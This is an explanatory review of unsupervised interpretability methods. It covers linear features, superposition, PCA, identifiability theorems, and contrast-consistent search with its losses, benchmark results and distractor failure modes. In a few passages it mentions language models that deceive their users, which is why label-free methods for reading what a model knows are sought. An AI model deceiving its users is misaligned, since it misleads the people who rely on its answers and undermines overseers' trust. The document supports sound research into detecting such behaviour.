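# Finding latent structure in neural networks without human concept labels

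## What it means to find structure without labels

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of numerical steps, and most of what it has learned about the input is encoded in the numbers in between. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. They usually start from a known concept, such as whether a sentence is in French, and test whether the numbers encode it. A smaller family of methods starts from the numbers alone, without a list of concepts. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction that behaves like truth, sparse autoencoders break the numbers into a large dictionary of components, and crosscoders build one such dictionary for two models in order to compare them. Researchers still dispute how much of these methods' output comes from the network and how much comes from the method and the people who set it up.

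### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which is often thousands of numbers long. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. The activation at any depth is therefore the sum of the original input vector and the outputs of all earlier layers (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

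A single coordinate of an activation, called a neuron, is often hard to interpret because many neurons respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look at directions, which are vectors in the same space as the activations. Projecting an activation onto a direction gives one number. For the activation (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), that number is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

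A feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents, whether or not anyone has found it. According to the linear representation hypothesis, features correspond to directions, so that an activation h is roughly a weighted sum:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a fixed direction, and each α measures how strongly that feature is present in a given input. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts, and the weak version covers only some. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak version. Simple linear classifiers succeed on many concepts, and adding a direction to the activations mid-run can shift a model's output in the expected way. The strong version looks doubtful because some experiments have found days, months and years laid out in circles, which need a plane rather than a line. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition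 in Neural Networks* that correlated one-dimensional features squeezed into a layer can also produce a circle, so this evidence is open to argument.

### More features than dimensions

An m-dimensional space has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more than m features by letting their directions overlap. A projection onto one feature's direction then also picks up some of the features whose directions overlap with it. This interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most inputs.

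Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case. Two features, f₁ and f₂, each equal to 0 or 1, share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. If only the first is present, h is 1; if only the second, h is −1; if neither, h is 0. Reading a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second is correct in all three cases. It fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and h is again 0. If each feature occurs independently in 5% of inputs, that happens once in 400 inputs, and the readout recovers about 95% of each feature's variance. A linear readout of h never recovers more than half, however rare the features become, so a poor score on a linear test does not show that a feature is missing.

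Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. Neurons that respond to several things are weak evidence for it, because a network can store two features along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Every neuron then responds to both features, even though the two directions do not overlap.

### Probes, and why anyone would give up labels

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the sentiment of film reviews. She marks a thousand reviews as positive or negative, runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer. She then fits a supervised probe, a small classifier of the form

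p = σ(θ · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting adjusts the direction θ and the offset b until p comes out near 1 for the reviews marked positive and near 0 for the rest. With the direction and activation above and an offset of −1, the probe gives σ(1), or about 0.73: probably positive. If it also does well on reviews that played no part in the fitting, sentiment is linearly readable at that layer.

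Being able to read a feature from a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. In experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues review, single neurons detected French text in models of several sizes. Switching off one such neuron raised the prediction error (the loss) by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

Labels are harmless for film reviews, but they become a problem where people are mistaken or do not know the answer. A label records what a person believes, so a probe trained on such labels may learn to predict that belief. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) say label-free methods matter because nobody has a ground truth for what a model knows, as distinct from what people think they know. Asking the model is not reliable either, since it may repeat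 a common misconception or deceive its users.

Labels also require someone to have thought of the concept already. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have any natural human description, and they note that most interpretability research has focused on concepts people readily understand. If a network sorts its inputs by a distinction nobody has thought of, nobody can write the labels needed to train a probe for it.

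### Principal component analysis and salience

Without labels, a set of activations is a cloud of points, one for each input. Principal component analysis (PCA) is an old and simple way to describe such a cloud, and Jeffrey Elman applied it to the internal states of a small language network in 1991. PCA first subtracts the average activation to centre the cloud. It then finds the direction along which the points spread out most, meaning that their projections onto it have the largest variance (the average squared distance from the mean). This is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest spread perpendicular to the first, and so on. In m dimensions, PCA yields at most m components, so it cannot give each feature its own component if the network represents more than m features.

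The salience of a feature is the share of the variance in the activations that it accounts for on a given dataset. Suppose a dataset of film reviews is half French and half English, and half of the reviews in each language are positive. Language moves the activation by +3 or −3 along one direction, and sentiment moves it by +1 or −1 along a perpendicular one. The variances are 9 and 1, so language has a salience of 90%, and the first principal component separates French from English. If only 2% of the reviews are in French and the network stays the same, the variance due to language falls to about 0.7 while the variance due to sentiment remains 1. The first component then separates positive reviews from negative ones.

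Salience is also a poor guide to what the network relies on. Shi and colleagues cite intervention results in which a component that accounted for little of the variance strongly affected the model's behaviour.

### What people still decide

The two sets of reviews show that the choice of data can determine much of what a method finds. Farquhar and colleagues found that the output of label-free methods also changed with details of the prompt around the data, and they know of no principled reason to prefer one prompt over another.

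Researchers also have to choose the objective, the quantity that the method maximises or minimises. PCA maximises variance, contrast-consistent search favours answers where the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one, and a sparse autoencoder favours accurate reconstruction from few components. Each objective is a guess about what interesting structure looks like, and the guess can be wrong without the method visibly failing. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the label-free methods they tested find whichever feature is most prominent, where "prominent" loosely means whatever the method's built-in biases favour. The variance that PCA maximises is a narrower idea than prominence in this sense, but it can be measured.

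The result is a vector, which a person or another model has to name. Usually the namer looks at the inputs with the largest projections and describes what they have in common. These descriptions can be wrong. The failures that Shi and colleagues collect include confident descriptions, based on such examples, of directions that were random. The vector's sign also has to be chosen, because PCA does not distinguish a direction from its opposite. If a component separates true answers from false ones, PCA does not identify which end is true. Farquhar and colleagues, following earlier practice, use labels only to settle the sign, by checking which way round agrees with the reference answers more than half the time.

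### Many descriptions of the same data

If language and sentiment had equal variance in the film reviews, every direction in the plane that contains them would have the same variance, and PCA could not distinguish the two original directions from any other perpendicular pair. A method that looked at more than variance might still find them, because the points sit in four clumps and the axes can be inferred from their positions. But if both features varied independently along bell curves of equal width, the cloud would be round and would look the same after any rotation, so no method could recover the axes from the points alone. This is the identification problem, in which different descriptions fit the unlabelled data equally well and we cannot use the data to choose between them.

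Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general result of this kind in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They studied images rather than language models. They assumed that each observation x is generated from randomly drawn hidden factors z = (z₁, …, z_d), such as the position and size of an object. A representation of x is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one coordinate of the representation.

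The theorem concerns two or more factors that are independent and have a probability density. For any such factors there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f, from the set of possible factor values onto itself, with two properties:

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Almost everywhere, each coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z.

The proof builds these maps explicitly. With two factors, it first replaces each factor with its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1. It then converts the percentiles into values on a standard bell curve, a and b. The joint distribution of a and b is the same in every direction, so the mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and each follow a standard bell curve. Reversing the two conversions returns the mixtures to the original scales. The new pair of factors has the same distribution as the old pair, but each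 new factor blends position and size.

A second image generator could start from the blended factors, undo the blending and draw the picture as before. It would produce the same images as the first generator, with the same frequencies. A representation that is disentangled with respect to one generator is entangled with respect to the other, and a method that uses only images cannot determine which generator is the real one. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even infinite data would not solve this problem.

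The theorem's assumptions limit what it implies for neural networks. The factors must be independent. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors but do not prove one, even in the longer *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020). The factors must also have a density, which excludes factors that take only a few values, such as true and false, and features that are exactly zero on most inputs. So the theorem does not directly cover a yes-or-no truth feature or the kind of sparse features that superposition requires.

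The result also holds for arbitrary generative models, so the second generator has to count as a serious rival. Restricting the candidates, when there are grounds to do so, can rule out many rivals. For example, a classical 1994 result by Pierre Comon identifies the components when the observations are a linear mixture of independent factors whose distributions are not bell curves. The linear representation hypothesis looks like a similar restriction that could make features identifiable, but superposition is an obstacle. Shi and colleagues note that the linear identification theorem in one recent review assumes as many hidden factors as dimensions, while a network in superposition has more factors than dimensions.

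Locatello and colleagues allow that the task may be possible, since real data may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit. But they argue that success requires assumptions about both the method and the data. The method must prefer some solutions over others, and the preferred solutions must be the right ones for the data. On this view, whether an answer is possible depends partly on the choice of data and objective, so researchers should state and test these choices.

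Their experiments show how hard the testing is. They trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, seven image datasets, six settings of each method's main parameter and 50 seeds (random starting points) per combination. They scored each model on how well it separated the true factors, which they knew. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and parameter setting together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. Models with a good seed often scored higher than models with a bad one, even when their parameter setting was worse.

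A researcher without labels needs another way to recognise the good runs, and Locatello and colleagues did not find one. Quantities that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, showed no consistent relation to the scores. Borrowing settings from a labelled dataset helped only a little. Settings that scored best under one seed matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time on the same dataset and measure with a new seed, but only 59.3% of the time on a different dataset. These were small models of simple images, and the percentages may not hold for the activations of a language model. But a researcher studying a language model has the same problem, because one of her runs may have separated the factors correctly and she cannot tell which one without labels.

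## How contrast-consistent search looks for truth

Locatello and colleagues argued that a label-free method needs an assumption that singles out the right solution. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) takes its assumption from the logical rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed searching a model's activations for a direction that fits this pattern, because they expected few other features to fit it. A researcher could then answer yes-no questions from the activations alone, without needing reference answers or trusting the model's output.

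### Building the pairs

CCS starts from questions that have two mutually exclusive answers. The researcher attaches each answer to the question in turn, which gives a contrast pair:

- x⁺: "Are cats mammals? Yes"
- x⁻: "Are cats mammals? No"

The two texts can also end in other answers, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review, or "choice 1" and "choice 2" for a story with two possible endings. The method doesn't require anyone to know which answer is correct.

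The model processes the two texts separately, and the researcher records the activation at the last token of each, h⁺ and h⁻. Burns and colleagues usually took these from the final layer. The model stays unchanged.

Contrast-consistent search requires that the activations already contain the answer in a form that a supervised probe could recover if someone had labels. Burns and colleagues list this requirement among the method's limitations. A model might be able to judge whether a statement is true but not do so when it is merely processing the text.

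### Subtracting the averages

The two activations in a pair differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. Only the difference in truth matters here, but the difference between "Yes" and "No" usually has a larger effect on the activations.

Suppose an activation has just two coordinates. The first is +5 if the text ends in "Yes" and −5 if it ends in "No". The second is +1 if the text is true and −1 if it is false. A probe that uses only the first coordinate can give every "Yes" text a probability near 1 and every "No" text a probability near 0. Its answers are confident and never contradict each other, but they don't depend on whether the text is true.

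To prevent this, CCS computes the average activation of all the "Yes" texts, μ⁺, and of all the "No" texts, μ⁻, and subtracts each from its own half:

h̃⁺ = h⁺ − μ⁺ and h̃⁻ = h⁻ − μ⁻

If "Yes" is correct for half the questions, the averages in the example are (5, 0) and (−5, 0). Subtracting each average from its own set sets the first coordinate to zero everywhere and leaves the second unchanged. Burns and colleagues also rescaled each set, but the method does not depend on rescaling.

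Subtraction removes any constant difference between the halves. It may leave other differences, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) warns that the most salient of those need not be knowledge.

Subtracting the averages can also remove some of the truth signal. If "Yes" is correct for 90% of the questions, the truth coordinate averages 0.8 among the "Yes" texts. After subtraction it is 0.2 for most of them and −1.8 for the rest, so its variance drops from 1 to 0.36. If "Yes" is always correct, none of the signal remains. Experiments in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* showed that unbalanced training data can make the method fail. Burns and colleagues avoided the problem by balancing their datasets so that each answer was correct equally often, but this requires labels, so their tests were not entirely label-free.

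### The probe and its two losses

The next step is to fit a probe of the same form as the supervised one:

p(x) = σ(θ · h̃ + b)

The output p(x) is meant to be the probability that the text x is true. A supervised probe would compare it with a label. CCS instead compares the two outputs for a pair, which we can write as p⁺ and p⁻, with each other. The first comparison is the consistency loss:

L_consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

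It is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe can achieve that without learning anything, by answering 0.5 to everything, so Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss:

L_confidence = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

This is small when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. It also has a trivial solution of its own, which is to call every text false. The full objective adds the two losses and averages over all n pairs:

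L_CCS = (1/n) Σ (L_consistency + L_confidence)

A few cases show how the terms trade off.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A probe that outputs the same probability for every input gets its lowest loss, 0.20, when that probability is 0.4. A probe that has found structure in the activations should therefore have a loss well below 0.20.

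The confidence loss does more than block the 0.5 solution. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each loss in turn while probing the language model Llama-2-7b. On film reviews, the full objective reached 87% accuracy, the confidence loss alone 81%, and the consistency loss alone 60%. They then ruled out the 0.5 solution by other means, fixing the length of θ and discarding directions along which the training activations did not vary. The consistency loss alone still reached only 58%.

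Their explanation is geometric. If the length of θ is fixed, a probability close to 0 or 1 requires a large projection, so the confidence loss, though it looks like a logical rule, also favours salient directions, along which the activations vary a lot. Without this loss, the probe can settle on a direction along which the activations hardly vary. Every probability is then near 0.5, so each pair adds up to about one regardless of whether its statements negate each other.

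Fitting starts from a random direction and adjusts it step by step to lower the loss. Burns and colleagues did this ten times per probe and kept the run with the lowest loss, which needs no labels. The starting point can greatly affect accuracy. Over 30 seeds, Schouten and Bloem got between 86% and 88% on film reviews, but between 49% and 90% on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Those are single runs, and keeping the best of ten by loss may narrow the range. Schouten and Bloem also recast the search as an eigenvalue problem, which has an exact solution and no seed. Their main version scored 82% on SNLI.

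### Turning two probabilities into an answer

After training, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ are both estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes". They rarely agree exactly, so CCS averages them:

p̃ = ½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

For the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 this gives ½ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, and the prediction is "Yes".

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, simplified this rule. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. Since σ always increases and the offset b is the same on both sides, that happens exactly when

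θ · (h̃⁺ − h̃⁻) > 0

The prediction therefore depends only on the difference between the two activations. A probe that assigns a probability of 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.7 to "No" is inconsistent, since both answers can't be probably true, but it still predicts "Yes" and may well be right.

*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a follow-up, reran the method with a modified version of the original code and found that probes often rated both answers true or both false on questions outside the training set. Their loss on those questions was sometimes worse than the 0.20 that a constant guess would get, although their accuracy stayed high. Fry and colleagues advise against treating the outputs as probabilities. On one question-answering dataset, a probe whose outputs clustered around 0.5 was right 98% of the time, while one with more confident-looking outputs was right 52% of the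 time.

### Which side is true

Nothing in the objective ties a high output to truth. If θ and b change sign, every probability p becomes 1 − p and every prediction flips. A pair at 0.9 and 0.1 becomes 0.1 and 0.9, but its loss stays at 0.01. When the two probabilities do not add up to one, the flip can change the loss slightly, as the first and last rows of the table show. This happens only because the confidence loss favors low probabilities, which is unrelated to truth. Schouten and Bloem used a symmetric version of the loss, introduced by Farquhar and colleagues, which gives both of those rows a loss of 0.02.

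Burns and colleagues scored both the predictions and their opposites against the reference answers and reported the higher accuracy. A probe that is right 30% of the time thus counts as 70% accurate. This method takes one bit of information from the labels of each test set, which has a negligible effect on the score of a useless predictor. Coin flips on 400 test questions would average about 52% instead of 50%.

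The flip matters more for random directions. The follow-up measured probes at their random starting points, before any training, and found an average accuracy of 75% on some easy datasets. A random direction is as likely to point towards falsehood as towards truth, so without the flip the average would be 50%. With the flip, the average is higher because correct and incorrect answers differ along many directions in these models. The fair baseline for CCS on such data is therefore closer to 75% than to 50%. Collin Burns accepted this baseline in a reply to the follow-up, but pointed out that going from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors.

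Burns and colleagues also described a way to tell which group is the true one without labels. Suppose CCS puts "Cats are mammals" and "Paris is in Germany" in opposite groups. One of them must be false, so "Cats are mammals and Paris is in Germany" is false whichever one it is, and the false group is the one that contains this combined statement. Joining the two with "or" identifies the true group in the same way. This works only if the model represents the truth of compound statements and the probe classifies them correctly. Burns and colleagues presented the method as possible in principle, but in their tests they computed accuracy with each group treated as the true one and used the higher result. A later comparison in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) scored CCS the same way.

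### The same search with principal components

If contrast-consistent search succeeds mainly because of the pairs, a simpler method that uses the same pairs should also succeed. Burns and colleagues tried one that takes the difference h̃⁺ − h̃⁻ for each pair, finds the first principal component of these differences, and splits the questions by the sign of their projection onto it. They called it contrastive representation clustering with the top principal component (CRC-TPC). In the two-coordinate example with balanced answers, every difference is either (0, 2) or (0, −2), so the component lies exactly along the truth coordinate, though its sign is again arbitrary.

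CRC-TPC averaged 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. A second variant, which searches for a direction along which the differences form two tight groups, however far apart, scored 70.2%. Fry and colleagues compared several objectives on the same kind of pairs. Averaged over five datasets and four sets of activations, principal components scored 73.1%, CCS 71.1%, random directions 63.9% and supervised probes 86.7%. The researchers concluded that the contrast pairs drive the success of CCS and that the exact loss is not essential.

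The loss does sometimes matter, though. For the projections a⁺ and a⁻ of the two halves onto some direction,

Var(a⁺ − a⁻) = Var(a⁺) + Var(a⁻) − 2 Cov(a⁺, a⁻)

Suppose the topic of the question has a variance of 10 in each half of a pair and a covariance of 7 between the halves, because the two texts mostly share a topic. The difference in topic between the halves then has a variance of 10 + 10 − 2(7) = 6. If truth has a variance of 1 in each half and a covariance of −1, its difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2(−1) = 4. CRC-TPC returns the topic because its difference has the larger variance, even though truth is the feature that reverses within each pair.

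Schouten and Bloem found a likely case of this with statements about which country a city is in. When they used the activation at the answer word, CRC-TPC was 99% accurate. At the full stop after it, CRC-TPC's accuracy fell to 51%, while CCS was still 98% accurate. The second principal component was 97% accurate there, so the information was available, but CRC-TPC uses only the first component.

### The original results

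Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets covering sentiment, news topics, story endings, inference between sentences, factual questions and common sense. They worded each task in about nine ways. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained on 60% and tested on the rest.

The main baseline was zero-shot answering, in which the model picks the answer it gives the higher probability. Models often lean towards one answer word, so the calibrated version shifts the threshold until the model picks each answer equally often. A supervised probe on the same activations served as the ceiling. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

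| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | CRC-TPC | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Average of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 90.5 |

The averages leave out T0 because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. T5 alone accounts for more than half of CCS's four-point advantage over zero-shot, and CCS did worse than zero-shot on RoBERTa. However, CCS's accuracy varied only about half as much as zero-shot's from one wording to another. CCS remained 12.5 points below the supervised probe, so it missed much of the information that a linear probe could use.

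These models are now old, and CCS is no longer a competitive way to get answers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, it scored 67.0% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K and 63.0% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, even with the best layer and the better sign. The paper's own label-free algorithm scored 77.0% and 90.9%.

In a more ambitious test in 2022, Burns and colleagues examined whether CCS could find the right answer when the model's output was wrong. They put a series of absurd answers before each question, for example that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They expected the model to give similarly absurd answers while still representing the correct ones internally. On UnifiedQA, a model trained for question answering, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

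This evidence is suggestive, but weaker than it sounds. UnifiedQA was the only one of the six models whose zero-shot accuracy fell substantially. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the odd input format rather than from the model imitating falsehoods. The result also depended on which activations Burns and colleagues used. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the output. The robust figures come from the encoder. On decoder activations, the accuracy of CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in the output itself.

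### What the results left open

CCS might merely recover the model's output indirectly. Burns and colleagues had better evidence against this than the misleading prefixes. They gave product reviews to a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in masked words. They placed the sentiment word in the middle of the text and masked nothing, so there was little reason to expect the output at the last token to be informative. CCS reached 93.7% accuracy using the activations, while a zero-shot method adapted to this setting reached 71.6%.

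They also tested whether each probe had just learned a quirk of its own dataset. Probes trained only on product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly higher than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. So whatever CCS finds in these models is partly the same for judging sentiment, topics and facts.

It is much less clear that CCS finds a single feature. The follow-up repeated the search, each time requiring a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and found 20 directions with accuracies close to the first. On UnifiedQA, the first direction was 92% accurate and the second 91%. Burns doubted that these were 20 different truth-like features, since two well-separated clusters in a space with many dimensions can be divided in many ways. For example, if every true statement sits at (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, …, −1), each coordinate is a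 perfect classifier by itself. The follow-up also found that removing the single direction that joins the average true activation to the average false one reduced accuracy to about 50%, which fits his reading. The 20 directions may therefore all reflect one distinction, but CCS had not found the direction that captures all of it.

The benchmarks could not show what that distinction is. People supplied the reference answers, and on questions about film reviews or well-known facts, what is true and what a person would call true almost always coincide, so a direction for either would score equally well. A low loss does not identify the distinction either, since Farquhar and colleagues later proved that arbitrary features can also satisfy the objective. What is true and what a person would call true differ only where people are mistaken or a model is deceiving them, and Burns and colleagues did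 not test CCS on deceptive models because they knew of no suitable way to do so.

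## Why contrast-consistent search settles on prominent features

A low loss is weak evidence that contrast-consistent search (CCS) has found truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved that every yes-no property of the questions has a matching probe with the lowest possible loss. The logic behind the loss therefore cannot explain why training produces one probe rather than another. Variance explains much of this, because CCS tends to find whichever feature differs most between the two halves of a pair, whether or not that feature is truth.

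### Any yes-no property fits the loss

Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. The rule could be whether the correct answer is "Yes", or whether the question has an odd number of letters. Now take a probe that gives the "Yes" text the probability p⁺ = h(q) and the "No" text the probability p⁻ = 1 − h(q). Three lines show that this probe is optimal and that its predictions reproduce h:

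- Consistency loss: [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² = (h − h)² = 0.
- Confidence loss: [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.
- Prediction: ½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)] = ½ (h + h) = h.

Neither loss can be negative, so no probe can do better.

"Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so the odd-letters probe gives 0 to the "Yes" text and 1 to the "No" text. "Is snow white?" has 11, so the probe gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No". The loss is zero for both questions, as it would be for a perfect judge of truth. Ten questions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 assignments of 0 and 1, and each corresponds to a probe with zero loss.

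These probes have to use the answer word as well as the property. A probe that output h for both texts would assign equal probabilities to "Yes" and "No", and its consistency loss would be 1. To reach zero, it must output h for the "Yes" text and the opposite for the "No" text. Truth also depends on both the question and the answer word. "Are cats mammals? Yes" is true because the correct answer is "Yes" and the text ends in "Yes", and changing either one makes it false. Truth is thus one of the properties that the theorem covers, and the loss does not favor it over the others.

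A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, because σ only approaches them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, that any probe can be converted into one whose predictions match any chosen yes-no property, without changing the loss. Wherever the probe's prediction disagrees with the property, we replace each of its two probabilities p with 1 − p. A pair at 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8, and the averaged prediction moves from 0.85 to 0.15. The proof uses the symmetric loss, which treats probabilities near 1 and near 0 as equally confident.

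### What the theorems leave open

Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that they proved only that such probes exist. CCS uses a linear probe, which may be unable to express a given property. Even if a linear probe can express it, training may never find that probe. A linear probe can track the number of letters on new questions only if the activations encode that number, in combination with the answer word, along some direction. Most of the 1,024 assignments probably don't correspond to anything in the activations.

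Linearity restricts the probe much less when the training set is small. Each GPT-J activation has 4,096 dimensions, but 600 training questions in a single wording give only 1,200 activations. With more dimensions than activations, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of the training questions with a loss near zero, as long as both labels occur. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* attributes the contradictory probabilities on new questions to severe overfitting. But a probe that had only memorised an arbitrary labelling would be useless on new questions, and CCS probes often do well on them. So training must usually find something that the activations encode more generally.

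The feature that contrast-consistent search finds depends on inductive biases, meaning the tendencies of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Farquhar and colleagues list the prompt, the optimisation algorithm and the choice of model as possible sources of these biases. They know of no robust argument that the biases lead to knowledge. They compare their result to Locatello and colleagues' theorem that images alone cannot determine the factors behind them.

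### Variance rewards confidence and consistency together

In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Walter Laurito and colleagues connect the CCS loss to variance. Let a⁺ and a⁻ be the projections of a pair's two activations onto some direction. After the averages have gone, both projections have a mean of zero, and the variance of their difference is

Var(a⁺ − a⁻) = E[(a⁺)²] + E[(a⁻)²] − 2E[a⁺a⁻]

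where E is the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large if the projections are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term is positive if the projections tend to have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency.

For a pair at +2 and −2, the terms add up to 4 + 4 + 8 = 16. A pair at +2 and +2 is just as far from zero but gives 4 + 4 − 8 = 0. A pair at +0.5 and −0.5 reverses perfectly but gives only 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1. A direction therefore needs large reversals to have a high variance. Principal component analysis of the pair differences (CRC-TPC) maximises this variance exactly, and CCS favours it more loosely.

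This explains why the two methods perform similarly. Farquhar and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with pointing out in 2023 that CRC-TPC was roughly 97–98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments. That ratio slightly overstates CRC-TPC's relative performance, since guessing already scores 50%, but the gap is still small for a method that has no explicit rule about negation.

Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS and PCA predictions on individual questions. Two independent classifiers with 80% accuracy would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent classifiers would in every case they tested. On its own, this is modest evidence that the consistency rule does little, because two quite different methods could also agree by failing on the same hard questions.

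The directions are less alike than the predictions. Fry and colleagues measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Directions from different CCS runs had an average similarity of 0.78 to each other, but only 0.17 to the top principal component. Random directions scored 0.02.

Fry and colleagues trace what CCS does to the shape of σ, which is nearly flat for large inputs. If a pair's projections are 1 and −1, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. If the projections are 6 and 4, they differ by just as much, but the probabilities are 0.998 and 0.982. So CCS needs pairs that are far apart and also centred near zero, while CRC-TPC ignores where they are centred. Fry and colleagues wrote this trade-off as a loss of its own:

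L = (λ − 1) σ_d² + λ σ_m²

Here σ_d² is the mean square of a⁺ − a⁻, σ_m² is the mean square of a⁺ + a⁻, and λ sets the balance between them. For one choice of λ, the resulting directions had an average similarity of 0.63 to those of CCS. The consistency requirement therefore affects the search by filtering out features that stay the same within a pair, but it lets through any feature that reverses, whether that feature is truth or something else.

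### How a distractor gets into the differences

The filter appears able to remove most distractors, which are salient features that a method finds instead of the intended one. Suppose every film review comes with a sentence saying whether a character called Alice thinks it is positive or negative. The sentence is the same in both halves of each contrast pair, so a direction that encodes only Alice's opinion has equal projections on both, and subtracting one from the other gives zero.

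But the model may also represent whether Alice's opinion matches the answer at the end of the text. This match does reverse within each pair:

| Alice's opinion | Match if the answer is "positive" | Match if the answer is "negative" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Negative | −1 | +1 | −2 |

The sign of the difference always gives Alice's opinion. Subtracting the averages does not change this when Alice likes half the films, because the match with her opinion then averages zero among both the "positive" and the "negative" texts.

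Laurito and colleagues explain the general mechanism by assuming that a model has a separate direction for some function of two features, such as exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of them is true. The same direction also represents whether the two features match, because a match is the opposite of XOR. When one feature is the answer word and the other is a distractor, their XOR reverses within each pair even though the distractor stays the same. Truth can also combine with a distractor in this way. Laurito and colleagues show that several such terms survive the subtraction and expect a probe to favour the most salient.

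The mechanism works only if models represent these combinations. Laurito and colleagues cite observations Marks reported in 2024 as evidence that they do. It is also plausible that models do so for answers in particular, because judging whether "Yes" is correct requires combining the answer word with what came before it.

A probe can therefore recover Alice's opinion even if the network doesn't represent Alice as a person with beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this about their own experiments with such a character. Their results are equally consistent with a feature for her opinion and a feature for whether two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" are the same word.

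### A worked case

Suppose the difference between the two activations in a pair has just two parts. The truth part is +1 if the review is positive and −1 if it is negative. The agreement part is +3 if Alice thinks it is positive and −3 if she thinks it is negative. Her opinions are random, so four differences are equally common:

| Review | Alice's opinion | Difference (truth, agreement) | Prediction from the first component |
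|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | (+1, +3) | Positive |
| Positive | Negative | (+1, −3) | Negative |
| Negative | Positive | (−1, +3) | Positive |
| Negative | Negative | (−1, −3) | Negative |

The agreement part has variance 9, the other part has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated, so the first principal component is the agreement direction. Its predictions match Alice's opinion in all four rows but match the review in only two, which is 50% accuracy on truth. The second component would match the review in all four. If the agreement part shrank from ±3 to ±0.9, the components would swap places and the first component's accuracy on truth would rise from 50% to 100%.

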